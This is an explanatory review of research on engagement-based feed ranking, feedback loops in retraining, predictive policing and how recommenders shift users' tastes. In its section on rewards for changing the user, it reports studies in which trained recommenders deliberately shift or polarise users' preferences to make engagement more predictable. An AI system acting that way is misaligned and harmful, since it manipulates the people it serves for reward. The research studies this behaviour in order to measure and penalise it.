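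The low-credibility posts had no overall advantage to begin with. Among 18,884 original posts with a credibility label, those from low-credibility sources received on average about a third as many impressions on X as those from mainstream outlets, possibly because mainstream outlets have more followers. But even among the posts with equal engagement, the simulated ranker gave low-credibility posts a lower average score under the 2023 formula, 3.94 against 4.42. The advantage that Li and Gao describe exists only relative to a formula that requires predicted replies or quotes. They write that the threshold narrows the gap between the two kinds of source, meaning that it removes this relative advantage. Low-credibility posts end up further behind in average exposure.

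The threshold also does not single out false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 of the labelled posts, and the threshold moved misleading posts down slightly less than the others. They found the same pattern in 851 posts with Community Notes, which are corrections that X users write and rate. This may be because people reply to false claims to dispute them. Adding a text classifier with a small weight pushed misleading posts down further, but Li and Gao trained it on the same 400 posts and present it only as a proof of concept.

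The simulation also simplifies X's system in ways that could affect the results. Its ranker used 18 features of the post, its author and its timing, so each post had the same score for everybody, whereas X makes a separate prediction for each viewer. The simulation never retrained the ranker, so the results cover only the immediate effect of a new formula. Li and Gao repeated the test with other ranker designs, training data and settings, and the direction of the effect stayed the same.

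### What users say they want

Engagement-based ranking treats reactions as evidence of what people want to see. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and those people report when asked "stated". X's ranking does well by revealed preferences, since people in Twitter's own experiments spent more time on the platform with a ranked feed than with a chronological one.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues applied the second standard in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, and a browser extension recorded the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. They also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order. For each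 post, they judged the emotions in it, described how it made them feel and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

Posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. They were also more partisan and more hostile towards the opposing political side, each by 0.24. After reading the ranked posts, participants felt worse about the other side, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. Yet they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. A language model's ratings of the posts gave broadly the same results, which makes it less likely that participants' biases produced them.

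This comparison accounts for the possibility that people simply follow angry accounts, because the chronological feed also reflects whom they follow. But it does not fully isolate the effect of the ranking formula, because only the ranked feed could include posts from accounts they don't follow.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the collected posts by how much each participant valued them. The resulting feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Two later studies found a similar mismatch between engagement and stated preferences. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that ranking posts by users' chosen values produced an order uncorrelated with that of their engagement feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults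 clearly distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed would put first.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026) asked people about their general values instead of about individual posts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes the design. In September and October 2024, 715 active X users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected their For You feeds and their feeds of followed accounts. The researchers matched the sample to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and openness to change.

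Participants followed accounts whose posts reflected their own values, but their values correlated negatively with those in the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify. In an article for the South African site Stuff, the researchers report that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, obedience to rules and public safety. In Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, Epstein explains that platforms use engagement as their main measure of interest because it is easy to measure.

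People may want to see some posts that conflict with their values, for example to learn what political opponents think. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed containing only agreeable values would be "a very scary and dark reality". Milli and colleagues provide better evidence about unwanted posts because they asked people whether they wanted to see posts like the one in front of them. But they asked about only ten posts from each feed, at a single moment in early 2023. The two studies used different measures more than a year apart, and both found that X's ranking departs from what its users say they care about.

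### When the replies are angry

Epstein and colleagues traced much of the mismatch to replies. According to 404 Media, people mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they often replied to posts that did not, though replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. When a user argues with a politician's press release, the algorithm treats the reply as engagement and shows the user more of the same. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, though the researchers do not know why. X may carry more right-wing material, or Democrats may be more likely to reply to posts they dislike.

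Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but a rough calculation shows how they could still contribute much of the total score. Suppose the other 93.2% were all likes and reposts, and the model's predictions matched how often people replied, liked and reposted. With the 2023 weights, which were still in use when Epstein and colleagues collected their data, replies would contribute between half and two thirds of the total score, depending on the mix of likes and reposts. With the August 2026 weights, they would contribute between about a quarter and two fifths.

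The study was observational, so it cannot prove that angry replies caused people to receive more of the posts that angered them. However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed the mechanism in response to the study. Bier wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of users seeing "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger), and that X knew about the problem.

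This is a problem for Li and Gao's proposal, which treats every reply as a sign of considered engagement. Suppose post C insults the user's political side and has a probability of 0.08 for a reply, 0.02 for a repost and 0.03 for a like. With the 2023 weights it scores 1.115, about three times the score of post A, the budget explanation. Its S_slow is 1.08, which is above the threshold, so it keeps 54% of its score while A keeps 19%. The threshold therefore increases the ratio of C's score to A's from about three to about nine.

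Li and Gao have some evidence against this worry. In their data, posts with angry or disgusted language drew more of their engagement from reposts than other posts did. But the difference was tiny, and a calmly worded post can still make people furious. They also repeated their simulation with three other ways of sorting reactions into quick and considered. None could separate hostile replies from thoughtful ones, because their ranker predicts only whether people will reply, not what they will write.

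The two findings are compatible, because mainstream news can draw a larger share of replies than low-credibility sources do, even if many of those replies are angry. But they support opposite changes to the reply weight. Halving it in Li and Gao's simulation slightly favoured low-credibility sources, while a high reply weight shows people more posts that provoke them. A platform cannot solve both problems with a single weight for all replies.

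X now treats some replies differently from others. Bier credits the July boost for mutual followers with reducing ragebait by an order of magnitude, presumably because posts from friends displaced provocative posts from strangers. The post that 404 Media quotes gives no method for measuring the reduction. It also gives the boost as fifteenfold, whereas the August code adds 15 to a weight of 5, making it four times as large. In November, according to Mick, X added labels for posts that seem to fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies do not count towards such a post's ranking, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that X had switched this on.

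## How retraining strengthens or damps a model's own effects

Li and Gao never retrained their simulated ranker, so their results leave out the feedback loop. If a platform overrates a video by chance, the extra views can carry the error into the next model. Whether the error then grows or fades with each update depends on how strongly the ranking influences viewers and on what the model counts.

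### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Performativity is the influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers crowd onto a road that an app shows as clear. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that performativity made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) incorporated performativity into the theory of machine learning.

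The standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. They judge a model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

The loss ℓ is a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data used to test them.

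A model is performatively stable if no other model fits the data it produces any better, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for videos. Suppose users would finish 70% of comedy clips and 30% of lectures if the platform had no influence. The platform predicts 50% + θ for comedy and 50% − θ for lectures. It displays videos with higher predictions more prominently, which moves the actual rates by a fifth of θ in the same direction. With θ = 0.25, it predicts 75% and 25%, and the actual rates are 70% + 5% = 75% and 30% − 5% = 25%. This model is stable because its predictions match the actual rates.

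The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts about 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are about 77% and 23%. These predictions are too extreme, but their average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the model's stronger influence on users makes them easier to predict. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this way of gaining accuracy "steering", as opposed to learning what people already do.

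### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model from any starting point if

εβ/γ < 1

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. The curvature γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so when γ is large, the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from the best model for a given set of data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the original distance. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

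Repeated retraining may also never settle on a stable model if people respond abruptly to its predictions. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more. If the app forecasts a jam, the road stays clear. The retrained model then forecasts a clear road, so drivers return and the road jams. The next retraining brings back the jam forecast, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

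In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice", because decisions so often depend on cut-offs. For example, public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level, and in Wisconsin the likelihood of graduating jumps at that level.

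One solution is to use several models and pick one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data pooled from all of them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that common training methods such as gradient descent produce a stable mixture however people respond to the predictions, as long as the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped.

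In the road example, the app could forecast a 49.9% chance of a jam half the time and 50.1% the other half. The first forecast causes a jam and the second prevents one, so jams occur half the time and no fixed forecast does noticeably better. The feedback has settled even though the forecasts are no more accurate than a coin toss.

The guarantees are also hard to apply to a large recommender. They assume a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. Even the faster method in Farina and Perdomo's later paper requires deploying a number of models roughly proportional to the number of parameters. At one deployment per parameter and one deployment every ten minutes, a million-parameter model would take about 19 years.

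A stable model can still be harmful. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never challenge them, even if a better model exists. "Better" here means only a lower loss, which usually measures prediction error. The bank's high interest rates may cause the defaults it predicted. A model that fills a feed with false posts may predict the clicks on them perfectly, in which case retraining has no prediction error to correct.

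### Two equally good videos

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied what happens when a model's influence is strong. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. If f(t) is the predicted watch time in round t, the actual average is αf* + βf(t). Retraining then gives

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

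The term f*, with strength α, is the stable signal, the part of watch time that does not depend on the model, such as the part due to a video's quality. The feedback strength β is the extra watch time that each unit of predicted watch time causes (it is unrelated to the smoothness constant above). The engineers choose δ, a penalty on large predictions. Such penalties normally keep a model from fitting noise in its training data, but here δ counteracts the feedback.

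Suppose videos A and B both have a quality of 1, but the first model happens to score A at 1 and B at 2. Let α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, with no penalty (δ = 0). A's next score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, and B's is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Quality adds the same amount to both scores, so each round multiplies the gap between them by β/(1 + δ).

| Feedback β | Penalty δ | A after ten rounds | B after ten rounds | Gap |
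|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 5.78 | 8.37 | 2.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.19 |

In the second row, each unit of predicted watch time produces more than a unit of real watch time, so both scores and the gap between them grow without limit. A penalty of 0.3 is enough to stop this growth, because 1.1/1.3 is less than 1. More generally, when feedback is positive, retraining converges if the penalty δ is greater than β − 1. The engineers can also rescale the scores to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt proved that the scores then become proportional to f* under positive feedback of any strength, unless they start out exactly opposite to f*.

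Hardt concludes that if a click depends 90% on ranking and 10% on quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. With β = 0.9 and no penalty, however, an initial error takes 22 rounds to shrink by nine tenths, and each round is a full retraining on data gathered under the previous model.

Video B also stays ahead of A in every row of the table. The formula assumes that extra watch time is proportional to the score, but a feed ranks videos, so a lead of 0.11 could be enough to keep B in first place, with all the extra views that first place brings.

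The conclusion about quality is weaker if some videos gain more from prominence than others. Suppose B is a short clip with β = 0.8 and A is a long lecture with β = 0.5, and both still have a quality of 1. Without a penalty, each score settles at αf*/(1 − β), which is 1 for the clip and 0.4 for the lecture. Retraining has converged, but the clip's score is 2.5 times that of the equally good lecture. With a penalty of 0.3, the scores settle at 0.4 and 0.25, so the ratio falls to 1.6. Hardt's paper covers such unequal effects and notes that the result need not be proportional to f*.

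A platform could estimate β from three successive versions of its model. In the first row of the table, B's score goes from 2 to 1.8 to 1.64. The second change divided by the first is −0.16/−0.2 = 0.8, which is β when there is no penalty. The estimate would also be useful to an auditor, but the method fails if viewers' behaviour is changing for other reasons too.

### If the stable signal is an appetite for sensation

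In Hardt's example, f* represents quality, but the mathematics holds for any f* that does not depend on the model. If people watch alarming videos for longer wherever the platform puts them, that preference is part of f*.

Suppose an accurate report has f* = 1 and a false, sensational one has f* = 2, and the first model scores both at 1. With α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and no penalty, the accurate report stays at 1 while the false one rises to 1.2 after one round and 1.89 after ten, approaching 2. Retraining has created a preference for the false report that the first model did not have. Stronger damping does not remove this preference, since with β = 1.1 and δ = 0.3 the scores again settle at 1 and 2, and rescaling them keeps the same ratio. To rank the accurate report higher, the platform would have to predict something other than watch time or add a separate measure of accuracy.

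How well this describes real feeds depends on the audience. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users did not prefer the political posts the platform's algorithm chose for them, so what holds people's attention can differ from what they want. People's appetite may also change with what they see, in which case f* is not stable. Hardt applies the same mathematics to language models that train partly on their own output.

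### Patrols that find crime where they look

Predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, is the clearest case of runaway feedback. Officers find crimes in the places they visit, and those crimes are added to the records the software uses next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues represented this process with an urn model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

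One officer patrols two areas. An urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each area, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour. It adds no ball for the area the officer did not patrol that day.

Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B on 11 days out of 21, or about 52%. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, about 52% of the first new balls go to B, but these also make visits to B more frequent. Once B has 52% of the balls, it receives about 55% of the new ones, and its share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two areas have the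 same crime rate, the long-run split depends on chance and on the starting records, so the software never detects that the rates are equal.

Ensign and colleagues then ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in an earlier study. Estimates of drug use implied that, of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the first should get 56.7% of patrols, but in the urn simulation it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported, which do not depend on patrols, reduced the error but did not remove it. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system used in Los Angeles, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of records. Its patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct level.

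One proposed correction filters the data before it reaches PredPol, discarding records in proportion to patrols without changing the software. If officers go to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time, the filter discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. A then adds records at 0.9 × 0.1 times its crime rate, and B at 0.1 × 0.9 times its crime rate. The two factors are equal, so the records again reflect the difference in crime. In the simulations, the filter brought the patrol shares close to the correct ones, though they still fluctuated.

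These results come from a model of policing, not from observations of a police force. They also assume that both discovered and reported crimes follow the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, in which case the correction might not work.

Hardt's results assume that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data and that the model predicts the outcome for each item shown, so the runaway patrols do not contradict them. PredPol counts incidents without adjusting for the number of patrols. A feed would have the same flaw if it ranked posts by total likes, since posts collect more likes when more people see them. X's ranker avoids much of this problem by predicting how a particular viewer will react to a post. It still learns little about posts that hardly anyone sees, and X only partly makes up for this by occasionally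 boosting such a post. A post's position can also change how people respond to it.

### How strongly search rankings steer clicks

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect of a result's position in real searches. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their Google and Bing results, without the search companies' involvement. The extension recorded about 57,000 searches over five months.

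Moving Google's first result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than 50%. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, on searches where these normally appear, the loss reached 66%. The effect of position was larger for searches with many candidate results. It also seemed larger on Bing, but participants made too few Bing searches for a precise estimate.

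The experiment puts a number on what researchers call performative power, the ability of a platform to change people's behaviour through its algorithm. For a population U and a set F of possible changes to the algorithm, it is

P = the largest value, over f in F, of (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what that person would do after change f, and dist measures the difference between them. In the experiment, each search takes the place of a person, and the outcome is whether the user clicks the original first result. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried only a few arrangements, so their figures are a lower limit on Google's power over clicks.

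They chose these arrangements because of a legal dispute. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, partly by ranking competitors lower in its search results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

The effect of position on clicks varies with what is displayed. *Performative Power* (2022) used an earlier observational study of search advertisements, in which the first slot drew about 21% more clicks than the second. By comparison, a Google result drew about 72% more clicks in first place than in second (100 against 58).

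The eighty volunteers were not a representative sample, and people may treat search results differently from a feed. The extension also changed only what participants saw, so the experiment measured a single pass through the feedback loop, without retraining. Even so, it is strong evidence that a ranking's influence is not negligible. Swapping two neighbouring results caused a large change in clicks, even though their scores may have been almost the same. A model trained on those clicks without correcting for position would mistake much of the effect of position for relevance.

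### Variety for one user and for everyone

Retraining may also affect how varied people's choices are. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate two years of shopping. For each purchase, a simulated customer followed a recommendation with probability η, and the recommender retrained every month. Barlacchi and colleagues measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all the purchases.

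At the end of the two years, customers who relied more on recommendations had spread their own purchases more evenly. Complete reliance lowered the average customer's Gini coefficient by 11% to 35% compared with no reliance, depending on the recommender. But for most recommenders, purchases across all customers became more concentrated, with variety falling by up to 28%. One recommender, LightGCN, more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases. Another, NeuMF, reduced the overlap by a third and left overall variety about the same as without recommendations.

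*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, by the same group, added music listening and tracked changes month by month, which altered the conclusion about individuals. Heavier reliance on recommendations still went with more individual variety at any given time, but each user's variety declined over the months at every level of reliance.

The group attributes the decline to the feedback loop, but the decline also occurred when η was 0 and users ignored the recommendations completely. The rule for independent choices may therefore be part of the cause. It took 40% of the options from items the user had already bought or played and 40% from items popular with everyone. A lower Gini coefficient can also occur without more exploration. With one recommender, music listeners spread their time more evenly over artists they already knew and discovered hardly any new ones.

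The concentration across all users depended on the market and the recommender. In the shopping data, the SpectralCF recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 when users relied on them completely. When reliance rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item in the group's example, rose 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%. In the music data the changes were much smaller, and a simple method that recommends items similar to a user's past choices directed more listening to niche artists. In both markets concentration rose more and more slowly, which suggests it was approaching a limit, unlike the patrols in the urn.

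The simulated customers' choices didn't depend on price, brand or novelty, so the percentages are poor estimates for real shops. Because every recommender was retrained monthly, neither study shows how much of the change came from retraining. Barlacchi and colleagues expect the frequency of retraining to matter and plan to test it.

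## How recommendations change what users want

Hardt's results on retraining rely on a stable signal, so they may not hold if a feed changes people's tastes.

People often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" as synonyms. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses "filter bubble" for the narrow selection of content that a recommender serves, and "echo chamber" for a change in a user's interest through repeated exposure. Someone whose feed shows only cycling videos is in a filter bubble, but their interest in cycling may not have grown. Both effects are hypotheses about real platforms, and echo chambers are harder to test for because logs do not record users' tastes.

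### A model in which clicks strengthen interest

In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a user has a level of interest μ in each item, which can also be a whole category such as cycling. The probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), so it is 50% when μ is 0 and higher when μ is positive. Each time the item appears, interest moves by a fixed step δ:

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + δ after a click, and μ(t) − δ if the user does not click

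With a step of 0.01 and a starting interest of 1, the user at first clicks 73% of the time, so each appearance raises interest by 0.0046 on average. After about 280 appearances, interest is near 3 and the user clicks 95% of the time. A user who starts at −1 drifts the other way and ends up clicking 5% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. Degeneracy is strong if interest eventually stays beyond any given limit, and weak if it passes every limit but may return in between. They proved that weak degeneracy needs only mild conditions. Interest must always have some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that each step be limited in size and that interest, once far from zero, move further away on average.

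Weak degeneracy alone is little cause for concern. Suppose people get bored, so that clicking on an item lowers their interest in it by 0.01 and ignoring it raises their interest. Interest then keeps returning to zero, but it is still weakly degenerate because a long enough run of unlikely reactions will eventually push it past any limit. For a large limit, this would take an extremely long time. The simulation by Jiang and colleagues included such items because it drew the step δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Their claim that interest in every item goes to an extreme therefore holds only for items with positive steps.

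The simulated recommenders each served five items per round from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. One ranked items by the user's exact interests and always served the top five, while another served five at random. The accurate one changed the user's interests much faster, because it served the same few items every round and the user usually clicked on them. The random one served any given item in one round out of 20. If every change in interest were the same size, the accurate recommender would move interests about 4.5 times as far in the long run (the square root of 100/5).

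Exploration, which means serving some items whose appeal is uncertain, has mixed effects. A little random noise in the accurate recommender's scores sped up the drift in interests, because it helped the system find items that shifted interest more each time they were shown. More noise slowed the drift. Adding new items can stop it, because an item shown a limited number of times can shift interest only by a limited amount. For this to work, the pool must grow at least in proportion to time, and the recommender must serve the new items. The accurate recommender kept returning to the same older items, and interests became extreme however fast the pool grew.

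### Other assumptions about taste

Jiang and colleagues assumed their rule for how interest changes rather than measuring it in real users, and other rules are just as easy to write down. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents tastes and items as arrows of equal length. A user's affinity for an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each recommendation turns the user's taste towards the item if the user likes it and away if the user dislikes it, in proportion to the affinity. If the affinity is 0.5 and the sensitivity to each recommendation is 0.1, ten recommendations of the same item raise the affinity to 0.83.

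Engagement is then very easy to maximise, because the system can pick anything the user mildly likes and repeat it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore studied the harder problem of recommending things people enjoy without changing their tastes. They found a mixture of items that nearly achieves this if the catalogue is varied enough.

In a simulation in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (Davidson and Ye, 2025), populations with neutral opinions were the most susceptible to polarisation, and viral content reduced polarisation. There is also some evidence that users get bored with similar content. In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), TikTok users gave higher ratings to sessions whose content differed from what they had watched before. These ratings of single sessions do not rule out a slow drift in taste, but they fit poorly with the assumption that more of the same content always increases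 interest.

People may also discover a taste that they already had. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) models a consumer who learns from the gap between expected and actual enjoyment. A provider that offers only things the consumer enjoys as much as expected can keep selling while the consumer learns nothing. In the sleep campaign described earlier, the platform may have discovered a taste that users already had. Luo and colleagues found that engagement stayed higher after the campaign, and they attribute this mainly to the recommender's retraining rather than to the clips' persuasiveness or novelty. More clicking after a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that a taste has changed.

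### Rewards for changing the user

In these models, changes in taste are a side effect, but a system rewarded for long-run engagement can also gain from causing them if some users are easier to predict or satisfy than others. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways for a system to predict clicks more accurately: get better at predicting its current users, or change the users so that prediction becomes easier. The paper calls the second "auto-induced distributional shift", a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. A news recommender could cause it by changing readers' interests or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

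Training a system only on immediate rewards may not avoid the problem. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners mostly did not. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Cooperation became common, although the rewards were the same. Learners that had happened to cooperate earlier had higher scores when the method selected which ones to copy.

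The same training method had a similar effect in a toy news recommender. It raised accuracy faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed more. When runs were compared at equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above about 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues had built both kinds of change into the simulation, so the result shows only that a training method can exploit them. Their remedy was to rotate learners among separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

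In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) study recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which teaches a system to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. "User tampering" means that such a system changes people's opinions as part of a strategy for gaining engagement. To test for it, they compare the learned strategy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the system is exploiting user tampering.

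In one simulation, a recommender showed a user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. If the user's chance of clicking stayed at 40%, showing only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise it to 75%, showing those first would get 0.8 clicks on average and the 22 left-wing articles after them would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

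The trained system found this kind of strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics, the second quarter mostly serving articles from the opposing side, and the second half serving articles from the user's own side. It could not polarise centrists, so it served them what they liked. A crude alternative that picked sources at random for ten articles and then stayed with the most successful one earned similar rewards, so tampering was not necessary for high engagement, but training repeatedly produced it. The polarising effect was an assumption, loosely based on experiments with real social media users.

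### Estimating a shift before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a company predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. A model trained on past recommendations and users' choices infers each user's preferences and how they change over time. The company can then use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would change under the new recommender.

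It also needs a standard for judging the predicted change, since people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues use both the tastes a user started with and those the user would have developed with random recommendations. They score the items people choose by how engaging those items would be under each set of tastes. A recommender that has changed people a great deal scores well only under their new tastes. The table gives the scores of three recommenders trained directly on simulated users.

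| Recommender | Under current tastes | Under original tastes | Under tastes formed by random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by shifting users towards tastes that made their behaviour more predictable. Judged by their original tastes, their eventual choices had no value to them. The short-term recommender shifted users in the same direction, though less far, so removing the incentive to shift tastes does not remove the effect. Carroll and colleagues call the loss from the penalty slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-run system and 8% lower than with the short-term one. The short-term system may be the fairer comparison for a company that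 does not plan ahead.

The researchers deliberately built an environment in which the recommender would benefit from shifting users' tastes. Their method also relies on a known rule linking preferences to choices, although it still worked fairly well when that rule was somewhat wrong. It is debatable whether random recommendations show how tastes would develop naturally.

### How far ahead real systems plan

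These incentives matter only if a deployed system can gain from the later effects of its recommendations. Carroll and colleagues name YouTube and Meta among the companies that have led work on reinforcement learning for recommendation, and report significant gains in practice. Other systems pursue long-term results indirectly. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Netflix optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for whether members keep their subscriptions. X's scoring formula by itself does not reward the ranker for changing what someone will like next month.

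Reinforcement learning does not necessarily optimize for effects months away either. Most such systems discount later rewards by a factor γ at each step. If γ is 0.999 per video and a user watches 400 videos a day, a reward one day later keeps 67% of its value, but a reward 30 days later keeps only about six millionths. Such a system could increase its expected reward by changing someone's mood or interests within a day, but would gain very little from slowly changing their political outlook.

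Even when rankers are trained only on short-term results, companies can select for long-run effects when they choose between them. For example, engineers might test several rankers for a month and keep the one that retains the most users. This is much like the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied. It is unknown whether such selection has produced rankers that shift users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much preferences are manipulated in practice. Training chatbots on user approval creates a related incentive.

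### Bots that copy real viewers

People feared that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards extreme videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated viewers' tastes from the recommender's influence by running bots as copies of the same viewer.

They drew viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and chose 125, most of them heavy in far-right content. For each history, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos from the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations: the top one in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers scored each video from left to right by its channel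 and calculated

preference = average score of the real viewer's videos − average score of the bot's videos

If the real viewer averaged 0.10 and the bot 0.04, the difference of 0.06 would count as the viewer's own preference for partisan content beyond what YouTube recommended. Under all three rules, following the recommendations led to more moderate viewing on average than the real viewers chose, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

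In another test, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to videos a centrist viewer had watched. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history.

This is good evidence against a fast automatic slide into extremism on YouTube in early 2023. It is much weaker evidence about changes in taste, because bots don't have preferences. The real viewing histories also came from people who had already been exposed to YouTube's recommendations. If those recommendations had already shifted someone's preferences, the method would count the result as the person's own choice. The histories covered only desktop viewing, and the bots compressed months of activity into two or three days. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline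 content, so the results do not apply to earlier years.

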